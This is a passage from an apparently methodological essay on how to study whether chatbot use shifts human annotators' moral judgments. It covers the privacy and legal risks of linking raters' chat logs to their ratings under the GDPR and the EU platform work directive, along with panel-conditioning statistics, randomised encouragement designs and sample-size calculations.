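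Tran, Lu and colleagues, in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the US, 82% of whom rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Each participant also judged 30 short scenarios in which an organisation received their conversations. Informed consent, anonymisation and the removal of personal details made the sharing more acceptable. Participants showed no detectable preference between a university researcher and an insurance company as the recipient, so a university's name may do little to reassure raters. The scenarios did not cover the most important case here, in which the recipient is the participant's employer.

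### What others could do with the file

An employer could dismiss raters whose views change, on the grounds that they have become unreliable. This would bias the remaining panel. It would also give the employer a pretext to dismiss almost anyone, since 95% of participants in the dilemma study changed at least one of six ratings within a week. The employer could also use the chat logs as a pretext if they showed that a rater had pasted task questions into a chatbot.

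If a client wanted its model to score well on moral questions, a labelling vendor could use joined chat logs and rater records to assign the work to people whose past judgments already agreed with the model's. An AI company could learn which arguments had changed particular raters' judgments, and train its chatbot to use those arguments more often. A company that both runs a chatbot and buys ratings may already hold both sets of records, and might need only a matching email address to join them.

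A rater's conversations could also be used against her in legal disputes. If she sues over her dismissal, the company may search them for evidence that she was careless or dishonest. A spouse might want them in a custody dispute.

### Conversations can identify people without their names

People's accounts of their lives can identify them even after their names are removed. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which professionals described how they used AI, after redacting some details. Tianshi Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the interviews with scientists. Of the 24 that mentioned published work, widely available AI tools with web search linked six to specific publications, and in some cases to one person. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents.

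Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and had been advised to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But Tianshi Li points out that the interviewer had told one large group of participants that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them. People who hear that may reasonably agree to publication without expecting anyone to identify them.

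Most raters have no publications to search for, so six in 24 isn't an estimate of the risk to them. An employer, however, wouldn't need to search the web, because it may already know where a rater lives, which days she worked and when she took leave for her father's funeral.

Better redaction helps. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, studied 53 of the same interviews, all of which an AI agent had already traced to a person or a small group. After standard software removed names and other explicit identifiers, AI models could still identify 26 to 40 of them. The researchers then had a language model find and rewrite passages that might identify each person. After this, between zero and seven interviews were still identifiable, and the rewritten text kept 72% to 76% of the information the researchers had set out to preserve.

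Losing a quarter of the information could matter a great deal in a study of moral advice. If the rewriting replaces a mention of a brother in prison with "a family matter", a researcher can no longer tell whether the conversation was about honesty or loyalty. Later AI models may also be able to identify people from rewritten transcripts that today's models cannot.

### What the GDPR requires

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers data about identifiable people. Researchers usually replace names with codes, which the law calls *pseudonymisation*. According to Bird & Bird's *Big Data & Issues & Opportunities*, the legal definition requires that nobody can attribute the data to a specific person without additional information, which must be kept separate and protected. A study with several waves needs such codes to match a rater's June answers to her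 March ones, so it can't make its data fully anonymous until the last wave is over.

Utrecht University's *Definitions in the GDPR* explains that pseudonymised data still count as personal data, but the EU's Court of Justice complicated this in September 2025 with its ruling in *EDPS v SRB*, a case about coded data that one body had passed to another. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the same data can now be personal for one organisation but not for an independent recipient with no means reasonably likely to identify anyone. In October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, proposed adding a provision on this to the GDPR. Critics expect the change to go further, and The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* relays a warning from the privacy group noyb that user IDs and similar pseudonyms would regularly fall outside the law.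 The Council still has to negotiate the text with the European Parliament.

In a study of raters, an outside statistician who receives only codes and a few ratings may have no realistic way of identifying anyone. Given the interview research, it is hard to argue the same if she also receives the text of conversations.

Article 9 of the GDPR also gives extra protection to data "revealing" political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs (text reproduced by Istanbul Bilgi University, 2021). One rating of a nurse's white lie reveals little about a rater's philosophical beliefs, but answers to twenty dilemmas, scored for attachment to rules and sensitivity to consequences as in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, come much closer to revealing them. An answer about abortion may reveal a religious belief. Article 9 also covers data on health and sex life, which people discuss with chatbots,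 so it would be prudent to treat the whole joined file as sensitive.

Researchers can use such data if the person explicitly consents to a specific purpose. Utrecht University also lists an exception for research in which getting consent is impossible or would take unreasonable effort. Researchers who question the same raters every few months could hardly rely on this exception, because they could ask for consent each time. Consent to a study of moral change wouldn't entitle an employer to use the answers to decide which raters to keep.

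### The directive on platform work

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) sets stricter rules for digital labour platforms, which organise paid work through websites or apps. Article 7 forbids them to use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to

- process data about workers' private conversations,
- collect data about workers while they are neither working nor offering to work, or
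- infer workers' political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs.

These limits also protect self-employed people and apply from the start of recruitment. The article makes no exception for workers who consent. According to the preamble, platforms shouldn't rely on consent because workers often can't refuse without harming their contractual relationship.

Talking to a chatbot may not count as a private conversation, but the article would still forbid a platform from automatically collecting raters' evening chats, because it bans collecting data outside their work. The rule on beliefs is harder to apply to people whose job is to make moral judgments. Legislators can't have meant to prohibit storing the labels that a client has ordered. But using software to calculate from those labels how strongly each rater favours rules over consequences comes much closer to inferring a philosophical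 belief.

Many labelling platforms should fall under the directive. Its preamble says that microwork platforms, which split work into small online tasks such as tagging, may count as digital labour platforms. To be covered, a platform must organise paid work at a client's request, at least partly at a distance, and use automated systems to monitor workers or make significant decisions about them. A site that only advertises jobs doesn't qualify, and a developer whose own employees rate its models probably doesn't either. The work must also take place in the EU, wherever the platform is based, so the directive doesn't protect a rater in Nairobi who works for a Berlin platform.

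Article 7 binds platforms, so a university could still recruit raters itself and study them under the GDPR. The directive might even help researchers, because it gives workers a right to take their personal data with them when that data was generated through their work on a platform. A rater could therefore try to obtain her own past labels and pass them to researchers. The platform might object that the labels belong to its client, whose rights the directive also protects.

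Another provision could work against raters. In disputes over the directive's rules, courts can order a platform to disclose relevant evidence it controls, even if it is confidential. This is meant to help workers who can't otherwise prove how a platform treats them, but if the platform also held their chat logs, those might become evidence too. Courts must have effective ways to protect confidential information, though it would be safer if the platform never had the logs.

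Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) reported that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, and that eight states, including Germany, hadn't published a draft. After the deadline, 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) cited a count by the news site EUobserver that also included Lithuania. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met some of the requirements. Raters in the remaining states generally can't enforce Article 7 against a private platform until their state puts it into national law, but the GDPR already applies to them.

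### A donation tool that shows people their data first

Researchers in the Netherlands have tried a way of collecting chat logs that gives participants more control. Niek de Schipper, a research engineer at the University of Amsterdam, describes it on the website of ODISSEI, a Dutch organisation that supports social science research. Karin van Es and Dennis Nguyen of Utrecht University wanted to know how students used ChatGPT, and 15 humanities students shared their conversations with the two researchers.

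Each student first requested a copy of their data from OpenAI, as the GDPR entitles them to. They then opened the file in Port, an application that runs entirely in the participant's browser. Port extracted only the conversations and displayed them in a searchable table. The researchers received nothing until the student had seen the table and clicked a button to share it. A research assistant helped with the process, which took between half an hour and an hour, and each student received a €15 gift card.

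The conversations could have revealed academic fraud, so Utrecht University signed a document assuring the researchers that they would never have to hand over the data for fraud or plagiarism cases. Raters who have used a chatbot to do their tasks would need a similar promise from their employer. But that promise would bind only those who sign it, and wouldn't necessarily stop a court from ordering disclosure. The employer would also learn from the request that its raters are being studied. It would be better to recruit raters independently, so that the employer doesn't know who took part or what data to ask for.

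Raters can give better-informed consent if they see their data first, but few people will read through two years of conversations before agreeing to share them. A rater who does, and finds a private conversation about her father, may decide to share nothing, and the study then loses her whole history. A tool could let her remove single conversations instead, but those about moral questions would probably be among the first she removed. As a compromise, the tool could count the removed conversations without recording their topics, so that researchers would at least know whose logs had large gaps.

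### What each protection costs

Researchers could also change what they collect and publish. The following protections guard against different people, so a study would need several of them.

| Protection | What it guards against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent key holder | Analysts learning who the raters are | Very little while the key exists |
| Topic counts instead of text | Anyone reading the conversations | Nobody can check or redo the classification |
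| Minimum group sizes | Readers singling out a rater in the results | Results for small groups, such as the heaviest seekers of moral advice |
| Added noise | Anyone calculating one rater's data from published figures | Precision, especially in small studies |
| Deletion dates | Later leaks, court orders and new uses | Further waves and later checks |

An independent key holder keeps the list that connects names to codes and never sees the ratings or conversations. This arrangement fails if the employer can recognise a rater by her answers. Six anchor items on a seven-point scale allow 7⁶ = 117,649 sets of answers. Real answers cluster, but after three waves most raters would probably still have a unique set. An employer with its own copy of the answers could then find a rater's row in a coded file, along with her conversations. Researchers should therefore collect the anchor answers themselves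 and keep them from the employer.

Collecting topic counts instead of full conversations would remove most of the private content. A tool like Port could classify conversations in the rater's browser and send only the number that concerned moral questions and the side the chatbot took. But a classifier small enough to run there would probably make more mistakes than a large model, and the researchers couldn't reread the text to find them. They could pay a few volunteers to share full conversations and estimate the error rate from those. The researchers would also have to decide in advance what to count. If they later wondered whether advice about honesty affected people differently from advice about loyalty, they couldn't find out unless they had counted the two separately.

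A minimum group size can fail to protect a rater's privacy when someone compares two results. Suppose a research centre publishes averages only for groups of at least ten. It reports that 20 raters gave the nurse an average of 4.50 in June. One rater then withdraws, and the centre publishes a corrected average of 4.53 for the other 19. The totals are 20 × 4.50 = 90 and 19 × 4.53 ≈ 86, so the rater who withdrew answered 4. People have to check results before release to catch such problems. Utrecht University's *What are pseudonymisation and anonymisation?* notes that researchers who work with data centres such as Statistics Netherlands often follow guidelines for these checks.

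Noise makes such subtraction unreliable. *Differential privacy* is the usual formal method. It adds enough random noise that changing one person's data can alter the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. Take the average within-person change of *n* raters on a seven-point scale. Each person's change lies between −6 and +6, so one person can shift the average by at most 12/*n*. One standard way of adding noise then requires a standard deviation of

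√2 × 12 / (*n*ε).

With 100 raters and ε = 1, the added noise is 0.17 points. If the ratings are as unstable as those of the sacrificial dilemmas, chance already produces an error of about the same size, so the study becomes about as precise as one with 50 raters and no added noise. With 1,000 raters, the added noise falls to 0.017 points, and the loss of precision is equivalent to losing only about 100 raters. But to release ten averages under the same overall guarantee, a researcher would have to make the noise in each ten times as large.

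A tool could instead add noise to each rater's topic counts before they leave her computer, which would protect her from the researchers too. The noise would shrink the estimated effect of chatbot use, as random reporting errors do. Since researchers would know how much noise the tool had added, they could correct for the shrinkage, but not for the loss of precision. Adding noise to the conversations themselves works badly because it often makes long texts incoherent, as Li and colleagues note.

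Deletion is the best defence against a court order, since nobody can disclose a file that no longer exists. The GDPR generally limits how long organisations may keep identifiable data, but allows longer storage for research with appropriate safeguards, so researchers may have to set a strict deletion date themselves. They could delete the conversations once they have classified them, and delete the key that links raters to their records after the last wave. After that, they can't add a wave or correct a wrong match, and a rater can't withdraw her data because nobody can tell which row is hers.

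### Whether raters should be tracked at all

Some raters might object to the whole idea because they sold their judgments about texts, not their private conversations or a record of how their moral views develop. They may also be unable to refuse, since people who work through apps can lose their income overnight if an app deactivates their accounts (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Even a careful study could do harm by showing employers that such tracking works.

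Refusing together would be safer than refusing alone, but it is also difficult. The directive requires platforms to consult workers' representatives before they introduce or substantially change automated monitoring. Self-employed raters don't have this right, and many others have no representatives. Parekh and Bell report in *EU Platform Work Directive* that Germany's Federal Labour Court decided in January 2026 that a delivery area run purely through an app can't have its own works council. Raters who work from home through a website could face the same obstacle.

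The main reply is that leaving the question unstudied can also do harm, and not only to raters. If chatbots shift many raters' judgments in the same direction, models trained on those judgments will advise large numbers of people who never agreed to that influence either. Experiments with assigned chatbots, like those of Lyu and colleagues, don't require anyone's private chat history, but they can't show how much raters' own chatbot use has already changed their judgments.

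This reply doesn't justify tracking by employers or platforms. They can't offer raters a free choice, and an employer can check whether its labels are drifting by repeating anchor items, without looking at anyone's chats. The reply is stronger for an independent study whose participants can refuse without their employer or platform finding out. Researchers should pay for the moral questions separately, so that a rater who shares no logs still earns that money. Any payment for the logs should be modest, because a large one would pressure the raters who most need the money.

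Participant codes and added noise protect the people in the data, but a published finding about a group can also harm raters who refused to take part. For example, if an independent study found that people who discuss ethics with chatbots become more lenient about lying, vendors might start asking all applicants about their chatbot use and turn away those who admit to it.

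## What the cases share, and a study that would combine them

Each study in this table questioned the same people more than once, but none compared changes in people's moral judgments with their own use of AI.

| Study | Moral content | Same items each time | Gap | AI exposure | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | Six dilemmas | Yes, with new names | 6–8 days | Not recorded | 461 began, 241 analysed over three waves |
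| Boerstler and colleagues | Kidney choices | Yes | Up to ten sessions in two weeks | Not recorded | 30 and 82 recruited |
| Keswani and colleagues | Kidney choices | Yes, reshuffled | About two days | Not recorded | 1,410 began, 404 analysed |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Hate speech labels | Yes, some translated | 2–8 weeks | Not recorded | 30 began, 22 analysed |
| General Social Survey (Halpern-Manners and colleagues) | Some questions | Yes | 2 years | None (before ChatGPT) | About 2,000 began, 1,536 returned once |
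| *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* | Eight wrongs | Yes | Minutes, then 14–16 days | Assigned | 53 began, 47 returned |
| Lyu and colleagues | Twenty dilemmas | Yes | One week, then two | Assigned at random | 124 answered three times |
| Fang and colleagues | None (loneliness, dependence) | Yes | Weekly for 28 days | Partly assigned, logged | 2,539 enrolled, 981 analysed |
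| Zhang and colleagues | None (well-being) | Mostly | About 12 months | Reported | 1,182 began, 439 returned |

The studies with the best records of everyday chatbot use included no questions about morality, and most of the studies with good moral items didn't record AI use. The two experiments with both moral items and data on AI use relied on chatbots built to persuade, and followed people for two weeks afterwards.

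How many participants a study lost depended on how researchers could reach them as well as on how long they waited. The GSS kept about three quarters of its respondents over two years, while Zhang and colleagues kept 37% over one year. They had followed Prolific's rules and collected no identifying details, so they couldn't contact people who had left the platform. They also changed a question between waves, first asking for one main reason for using chatbots and then having people rate each reason separately, so the answers weren't directly comparable. Questions about AI use need to stay the same between waves, as the moral items do.

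### One equation for a rating

A combined study would put the same moral items to working raters over several waves and record each rater's AI use. For one item, its analysis could start from this equation:

Yᵢₜ = μᵢ + γₜ + bXᵢₜ + τ(kᵢₜ) + εᵢₜ.

Yᵢₜ is the rating that rater *i* gives at wave *t*. μᵢ is her usual rating of this item, such as a 5 for the nurse's comforting lie. γₜ is the effect of anything that shifts all raters at that wave, such as a news story about a hospital. Xᵢₜ is her AI exposure, and *b* is the change in her rating per unit of exposure. τ is the effect of having been asked *k* times before, which is zero the first time. ε is everything else. With several items, μ and γ have separate values for each.

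The earlier sum for a single rating combined all lasting change in one term, C. The equation divides C into a part shared by all raters (γ), a part associated with AI exposure (*b*X) and a remainder in ε, such as the effect of a bereavement. Because that remainder can last, a rater's errors in June and September may resemble each other. The researcher therefore has to calculate the uncertainty of *b* from the number of raters, not the number of ratings.

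The researcher also has to decide what X counts. Suppose a rater has ten conversations about honesty between March and June and none afterwards, and each conversation permanently lowers her rating by 0.05. Her ratings in March, June and September are 5, 4.5 and 4.5. If X is the running total (0, 10, 10), the regression recovers −0.05. If X counts only conversations since the last wave (0, 10, 0), it gives −0.025, because her September rating stays low without any recent conversations. The recent count would be the better choice for an influence that wears off. Choosing one measure in advance and reporting the other as a check is safest.

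### Why repeated asking can look like the passing of time

Suppose one group of raters joins in March and another in June, and everyone answers every wave after joining. These are their average ratings of the nurse.

| | March | June | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined in March | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Joined in June | | 5.0 | 4.8 |

One explanation is that both groups started at 5.0 and being asked lowered their later ratings by 0.2 points each time. Another is that being asked had no effect, all raters became 0.2 points stricter every three months, and the June group started out more lenient. Both explanations fit all five numbers exactly, and so does any mixture of the two.

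The algebra shows why more data of the same kind wouldn't help. If a rater joined at wave *e* and has answered every wave since, she has answered *t* − *e* times before. If each earlier asking changes her rating by *c*, the total effect is

c(t − e) = ct − ce.

The term *ct* is the same for everyone at a given wave, so the period term can absorb it. The term *ce* never changes for a given rater, so her personal level can absorb it. The regression can therefore fit the data equally well with any value of *c*.

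Okubo (2026), in *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models*, proves this for panels in general. Adding new groups at different times doesn't solve the problem. Smith and Son (2010), in *An Analysis of Panel Attrition and Panel Change*, explain that the 2010 round of the GSS, for example, combined a new sample with people answering for the second and third times. Comparing new and experienced respondents shows the effect of having been asked before only if the groups would otherwise have answered alike, an assumption behind every refreshment sample.

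If new groups join at every wave and the last ones stay long enough, researchers can tell whether the effect of repeated asking speeds up or slows down, but not how much it changes with each asking. If new groups join only every fourth wave, even the speeding up or slowing down becomes uncertain, because an effect that repeats every four askings looks the same as a change over calendar time. Okubo gives the example of a Japanese panel that added people at waves 5 and 13.

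A researcher could settle the value of *c* by assuming that the effect stops growing after, say, the third asking. But they couldn't confirm that assumption from the answers, because an effect that kept growing steadily would fit the answers equally well.

### What this means for the estimate of *b*

The person and period terms hide *c* because they absorb any effect that grows steadily with each asking. Okubo shows that, for the same reason, such an effect doesn't bias *b*, the estimated effect of exposure, provided it is the same on average for raters with different levels of exposure. If all raters joined at the same wave, the period term absorbs an effect of any shape. Otherwise, an effect that is strong at first and then fades can bias *b*. Adding a separate term for each number of earlier askings corrects this, but the correction is imprecise if raters joined at only a few different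 waves.

The correction fails completely if exposure depends on how long a rater has been in the study. If a researcher gives each rater a chatbot subscription at that rater's third wave, the third asking and the subscription always coincide, and no regression can separate their effects. Statistical software may still print a value for *b*, depending on which term it drops. The effect of the first two askings can also look like a change of view that began before the rater had the chatbot.

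The assumption that conditioning is unrelated to AI exposure may not hold. A rater who has judged the nurse's case may ask a chatbot about it that evening, and the survey would then have caused some of the exposure it was meant to measure. If the raters who do this would have thought hardest about the question anyway, *b* will include some of the effect of their own thinking.

### Skipping waves by lot

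A researcher can measure the effect of earlier askings by randomly choosing some raters to skip a wave. Suppose a random half of the raters who joined in March aren't asked in June. Before the September wave, that half will have answered once and the other half twice. If each asking lowers ratings by 0.2, the half that skipped June should average 4.8 in September and the other half 4.6. If ratings are falling for some other reason that affects everyone, both halves should average 4.6.

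In the equation, the number of times a rater has been asked before is now *t* − *e* − *s*, where *s* is the number of waves she has skipped. The period term can't absorb *s* because it differs between raters who joined at the same time, and her personal level can't absorb it because it rises when she skips a wave.

It is essential to choose by lot who misses a month, because a rater who misses June because of a divorce may differ from the others in ways that affect her judgments. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024*, on a panel of Austrian voters, illustrates the weaker method of comparing people without random assignment. By the wave after the 2024 election, some members had answered up to 23 waves and others had joined recently. The researchers examined whether the number of completed waves was related to signs of careless answering, such as failed attention checks and identical answers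 to every item in a grid. But people who complete 23 waves may have been more careful from the start.

Planned breaks that are the same for everyone help less than breaks assigned at random. The US Current Population Survey interviews households for four months in a row, leaves them alone for eight, and interviews them for four more. If each interview changes answers by the same amount, answers should change no more between the fourth and fifth interviews than between any other two in a row. If answers change steadily by the month, they should change nine times as much, because nine months have passed. Okubo shows that the survey can distinguish these two patterns if at least ten monthly groups join in succession. But it can't distinguish them from every more complicated pattern, as random assignment can.

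Researchers could also have raters skip single items instead of whole waves, which keeps every rater in contact with the study. Large panels already divide questions this way. According to *Norwegian citizens’ responses to influxes of asylum seekers*, the Norwegian Citizen Panel asked a random 1,203 members a question about immigration in 2016, and asked another random group about behaviour towards asylum seekers. In 2022, it asked the whole panel all of these questions. But skipping an item doesn't remove the effect of similar ones. A rater who has just judged a doctor's lie has already thought about a similar lie by a nurse, so a study of raters should also have them skip some whole waves.

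### An effect that everyone shares

The period term also absorbs any AI influence that is equal for everyone. Suppose all raters go from two conversations a week about moral questions to six, and each weekly conversation lowers the rating of the nurse by 0.1. Every rating falls by 0.4. The regression attributes the fall to the period and can't estimate *b*, because everyone's exposure changed by the same amount. This would be the worst case for a developer who trains on the ratings, since averaging across raters wouldn't remove the error.

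Influence between raters also hides part of the effect. Suppose half the raters go from two weekly conversations to six and the other half from two to four. If each extra conversation lowers ratings by 0.1, the two groups' ratings should fall by 0.4 and 0.2, and the regression correctly gives −0.1 per conversation. But if the lighter users also pick up the chatbot's view from colleagues, their ratings might fall by 0.3. The regression would then give −0.05, even though AI has moved the pool's average further than it would have without that influence.

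A researcher can look for a shared influence by choosing items on which chatbots lean in different directions. If the chatbots argue for strictness about the nurse but for leniency about a son who doesn't visit his mother, a pool of annotators under their influence should become stricter about the nurse and more lenient about the son. A general drift towards strictness wouldn't produce this pattern. But a public debate in which people made the same arguments as the chatbots could produce it, so the pattern would be evidence of a shared AI influence but not proof.

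### When changing views lead people to AI

Following individuals doesn't show which of two changes caused the other. Suppose a rater's marriage ends in April and she becomes stricter about lying. Her ratings in March, June and September are 5, 4 and 4. In July, she starts to discuss the divorce with a chatbot, so she has 0, 0 and 8 conversations a week at the three waves. If everyone else's ratings and chatbot use stay the same, the regression gives a *b* of about −0.06 per conversation, even though her view changed before she started using the chatbot.

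A partial check is whether a rater's AI use at the next wave predicts her present rating. If the chatbot is the cause, later use should predict the rating only because heavy users tend to remain heavy users. The check would catch this rater, but not one whose view and AI use both changed between the same two waves.

Another common method, the *cross-lagged panel model*, uses the order of events more directly. It predicts the later rating from the earlier rating and earlier AI use, and it predicts later AI use from the same two variables. If earlier use predicts the later rating, researchers often conclude that use came first and had an effect. Zhang and colleagues used equations of this kind and found that people who had used Character.AI mainly for companionship used it more intensively a year later, and that more intensive users later sought more companionship. They took this as a sign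 that companionship-seeking and intensive use reinforce each other.

The method's main weakness is that it mixes stable differences between people with changes within them. Suppose AI has no effect on anyone's moral views, but people with a lenient outlook use it more, so that first-wave use correlates at 0.3 with ratings at both waves. If ratings have a retest correlation of 0.66, the model will give earlier AI use a standardised effect of

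0.3 × (1 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.11.

This happens because a single rating measures a person's outlook imperfectly, and her AI use gives more information about it. The same could be true of the Character.AI results. Someone who is fond of chatbots may score high on companionship and intensity in both years, with neither causing the other.

A later version, the *random-intercept* cross-lagged model, gives each person a stable level on each variable and tests whether a departure from that level in one variable predicts a later departure in the other. It needs at least three waves, so two-wave studies can't use it. Removing the stable level also discards much of the information about exposure. If a chatbot had already changed a rater's view before the first wave, the model would treat that change as part of her stable level and leave it out of the estimated effect. The model also doesn't correct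 for the divorce, which changed both the rater's view and her AI use. Most adult raters have probably used chatbots for years, so even a perfect analysis of this kind would measure only the influence of further use.

### Encouragement and delayed access

To break the link between a rater's circumstances and her AI use, a researcher can randomly encourage some raters to use AI more. Suppose half the raters receive a free subscription to an ordinary chatbot and a weekly message that suggests discussing a personal decision with it. Their conversations about moral questions rise to four a week, compared with two in the other half. If their ratings then end up 0.10 points lower on average, the estimated effect per weekly conversation is

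−0.10 / (4 − 2) = −0.05.

Divorces and bereavements should be about equally common in both halves, so they can't explain the difference. The researcher has to compare everyone who was encouraged, including those who ignored the messages, with everyone who wasn't. Comparing only the raters who followed the suggestion would bring back the original problem, since people with troubles are more likely to follow it.

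The calculation assumes that encouragement affects ratings only through chatbot use. A weekly reminder to think about one's decisions could change a rater's views even if the rater never opened a chatbot, so the other half should receive a similar message that suggests writing the decision down. The estimate also applies only to raters who use a chatbot more when encouraged. Raters who already consult one every evening won't use it much more, and those who dislike chatbots may never start.

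*Delayed access* is a gentler version. The researcher promises all raters the subscription and randomly chooses who gets it now and who gets it after the last wave. Those who wait have a reason to stay in the study. But the researcher can't stop them from using other chatbots in the meantime, so the study compares more AI use with less, rather than with none. The random assignment must also be independent of how long each rater has been in the study.

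Either design encourages people to take moral advice from a system that may change their views, so the researchers should tell participants this before they agree to take part. They don't need to say which answers the chatbot tends to favor on the anchor items.

### How many raters

Suppose a researcher wants to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two equal groups in how much their ratings of one item change. This is roughly 0.4 points on the seven-point scale. With a retest correlation of 0.66, which Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found for sacrificial dilemmas, each rater's change has a variance of 2(1 − 0.66) = 0.68. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is

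2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.68 / 0.2² ≈ 267.

If only 37.1% of people return, as in the Character.AI panel, each group must start with about 720 people, or 1,440 in all. Recruiting more people makes up for the lost precision but doesn't correct any bias in who leaves.

If people were assigned to groups at random, the researcher can reduce the 267 to about 222 by using the first rating to predict each later one, instead of subtracting the first from the later. This allows for regression to the mean. If people chose their own groups, the same adjustment could create a false effect of AI use, as it did in the cross-lagged example.

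Using more items helps much more, in theory. If each rater judges twelve items and the errors are independent, the number of raters needed falls from 267 to about 23. But this also assumes that AI has the same effect on every item and every person, which is unlikely.

| What is different | Raters needed per group |
|---|---|
| Nothing: same effect everywhere, independent errors | 23 |
| A quarter of people move by 0.8, the rest not at all | 46 |
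| Errors in a person's answers correlate at 0.3 | 96 |
| Only three of the twelve items move, by 0.2 each | 356 |

The last row shows that including irrelevant items can increase the number of raters a study needs. If AI affects only three of twelve items, averaging all twelve reduces the mean effect to 0.05, and the study needs more raters than it would with one well-chosen item. Averaging only the three affected items would require 89 raters per group. It is therefore important to predict which items chatbots will affect before collecting any answers.

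Encouraging raters to use a chatbot makes the effect much harder to detect. If only 30% of them use it more as a result, and those raters' ratings move by 0.2 standard deviations, the average difference between the groups is 0.06 standard deviations. Detecting that difference on one item would take nearly 3,000 raters per group still in the study at the end.

### Choosing the items

A balanced set of items can bring this number down. Before the study, the researcher would put many everyday dilemmas to the most widely used chatbots, repeatedly and in different words, and have a separate group of raters judge them. She would then choose twelve:

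- four on which the chatbots are stricter than the raters,
- four on which they are more lenient, and
- four on which they have no consistent lean.

The main score would be a rater's average movement towards the chatbots' side on the first eight items. That side is the lower rating on four of them and the higher rating on the other four, so a bad mood that makes her harsher about everything cancels out, as does any tendency to grow stricter when asked repeatedly. If such moods make the errors in her answers correlate at 0.3, the shared error cancels and only the remaining 70% of the error variance has to average out over the eight items. The study would then need about 260 raters per group at the end instead of nearly 3,000. If it lost raters at the rate the Character.AI panel did, each group would have to start with about 700.

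The direction that counts as moving towards the chatbots must be fixed for each item, not for each rater. Otherwise regression to the mean could look like persuasion, as in the Hong Kong experiment. With a fixed direction, raters with high first answers and raters with low ones would have to move the same way to count, and random assignment would spread any remaining drift equally over both groups.

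The items should be separate from the raters' paid work and come with instructions that never change. Raters should be able to say they are undecided, and the study should repeat a few items within each session to measure how much a rater's answers vary from moment to moment.

### Waves and leavers

Five waves at three-month intervals would cover a year. Encouragement would begin after the second wave, at month 3, and end at month 9. Everyone would answer at months 0, 9 and 12. A separate random draw would assign a third of the raters to skip month 3, a third to skip month 6, and the rest to skip neither. The main comparison would be the change from month 0 to month 9. The answers at month 12 would show whether a difference lasts after the encouragement ends, though people who have got used to confiding in a chatbot may continue without being prompted.

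Monthly waves would give more data, but raters would remember more of their earlier answers. Waves a year apart would miss short-lived influences and give raters more time to drop out. Three months is a compromise, and nobody has tested that interval on moral items with raters.

Detecting conditioning may take more raters than detecting the effect of encouragement. If the raters were split equally between those who skipped a wave and those who didn't, finding a difference of 0.1 standard deviations on one item would take about 1,070 raters in each half. The balanced score can't detect a general shift towards strictness because it is designed to cancel one. The researcher would have to average the items without reversing any, and might still miss small effects.

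At the start, an independent key holder would collect contact details that work outside the labelling platform, under the protections for linked data described earlier. People who stop working as raters would stay in the study, because their later answers show what the panel has lost. Those who want to leave the study would get a short version with only the eight main items and a question about why they are leaving. The researcher would also compare how many people return in each group. If encouragement drives people away, the groups would no longer be alike, and she would have to report how far the missing answers could change the result.

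### Results that would count

The researcher should write down what each result would mean before the first wave.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Encouraged raters use chatbots more and move towards the chatbots' side on the eight items, but not on the other four | Evidence that AI use changes moral judgments |
| The same, and the difference remains at month 12 | The change lasts at least three months, or the extra use has continued |
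| Encouraged raters use chatbots more, but the groups change equally, and the confidence interval excludes 0.06 | Evidence against an effect as large as the study was built to detect |
| Encouragement doesn't increase use | No information about AI |
| Raters who chose to use AI more change more, but encouraged raters don't | People whose views are changing may seek out AI |
| Both groups move towards the chatbots' side | Shared influence, influence between raters, or public debate |
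| Raters who skipped a wave change less than the others | An effect of repeated questioning |

A nonsignificant difference wouldn't by itself count against an AI effect. If the estimate were 0.03 with an interval from −0.01 to 0.07, the result would be compatible both with no effect and with an effect slightly larger than the study was designed to find.

The fifth result may also arise because conversations that people start because they are troubled influence them more than conversations suggested by a weekly message. To tell these explanations apart, the researcher could check the logs for signs that a rater had already changed her mind when the conversation began.

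Updates to the chatbots could provide further evidence. The researcher would ask each major chatbot about the twelve items every month, since a new version may argue differently from the last. Suppose one company's chatbot switches from defending the nurse to criticising her, while its competitors still defend her. If raters who already used that chatbot then became stricter than those who used the others, neither repeated questioning nor a news story that reached everyone could easily explain the difference.
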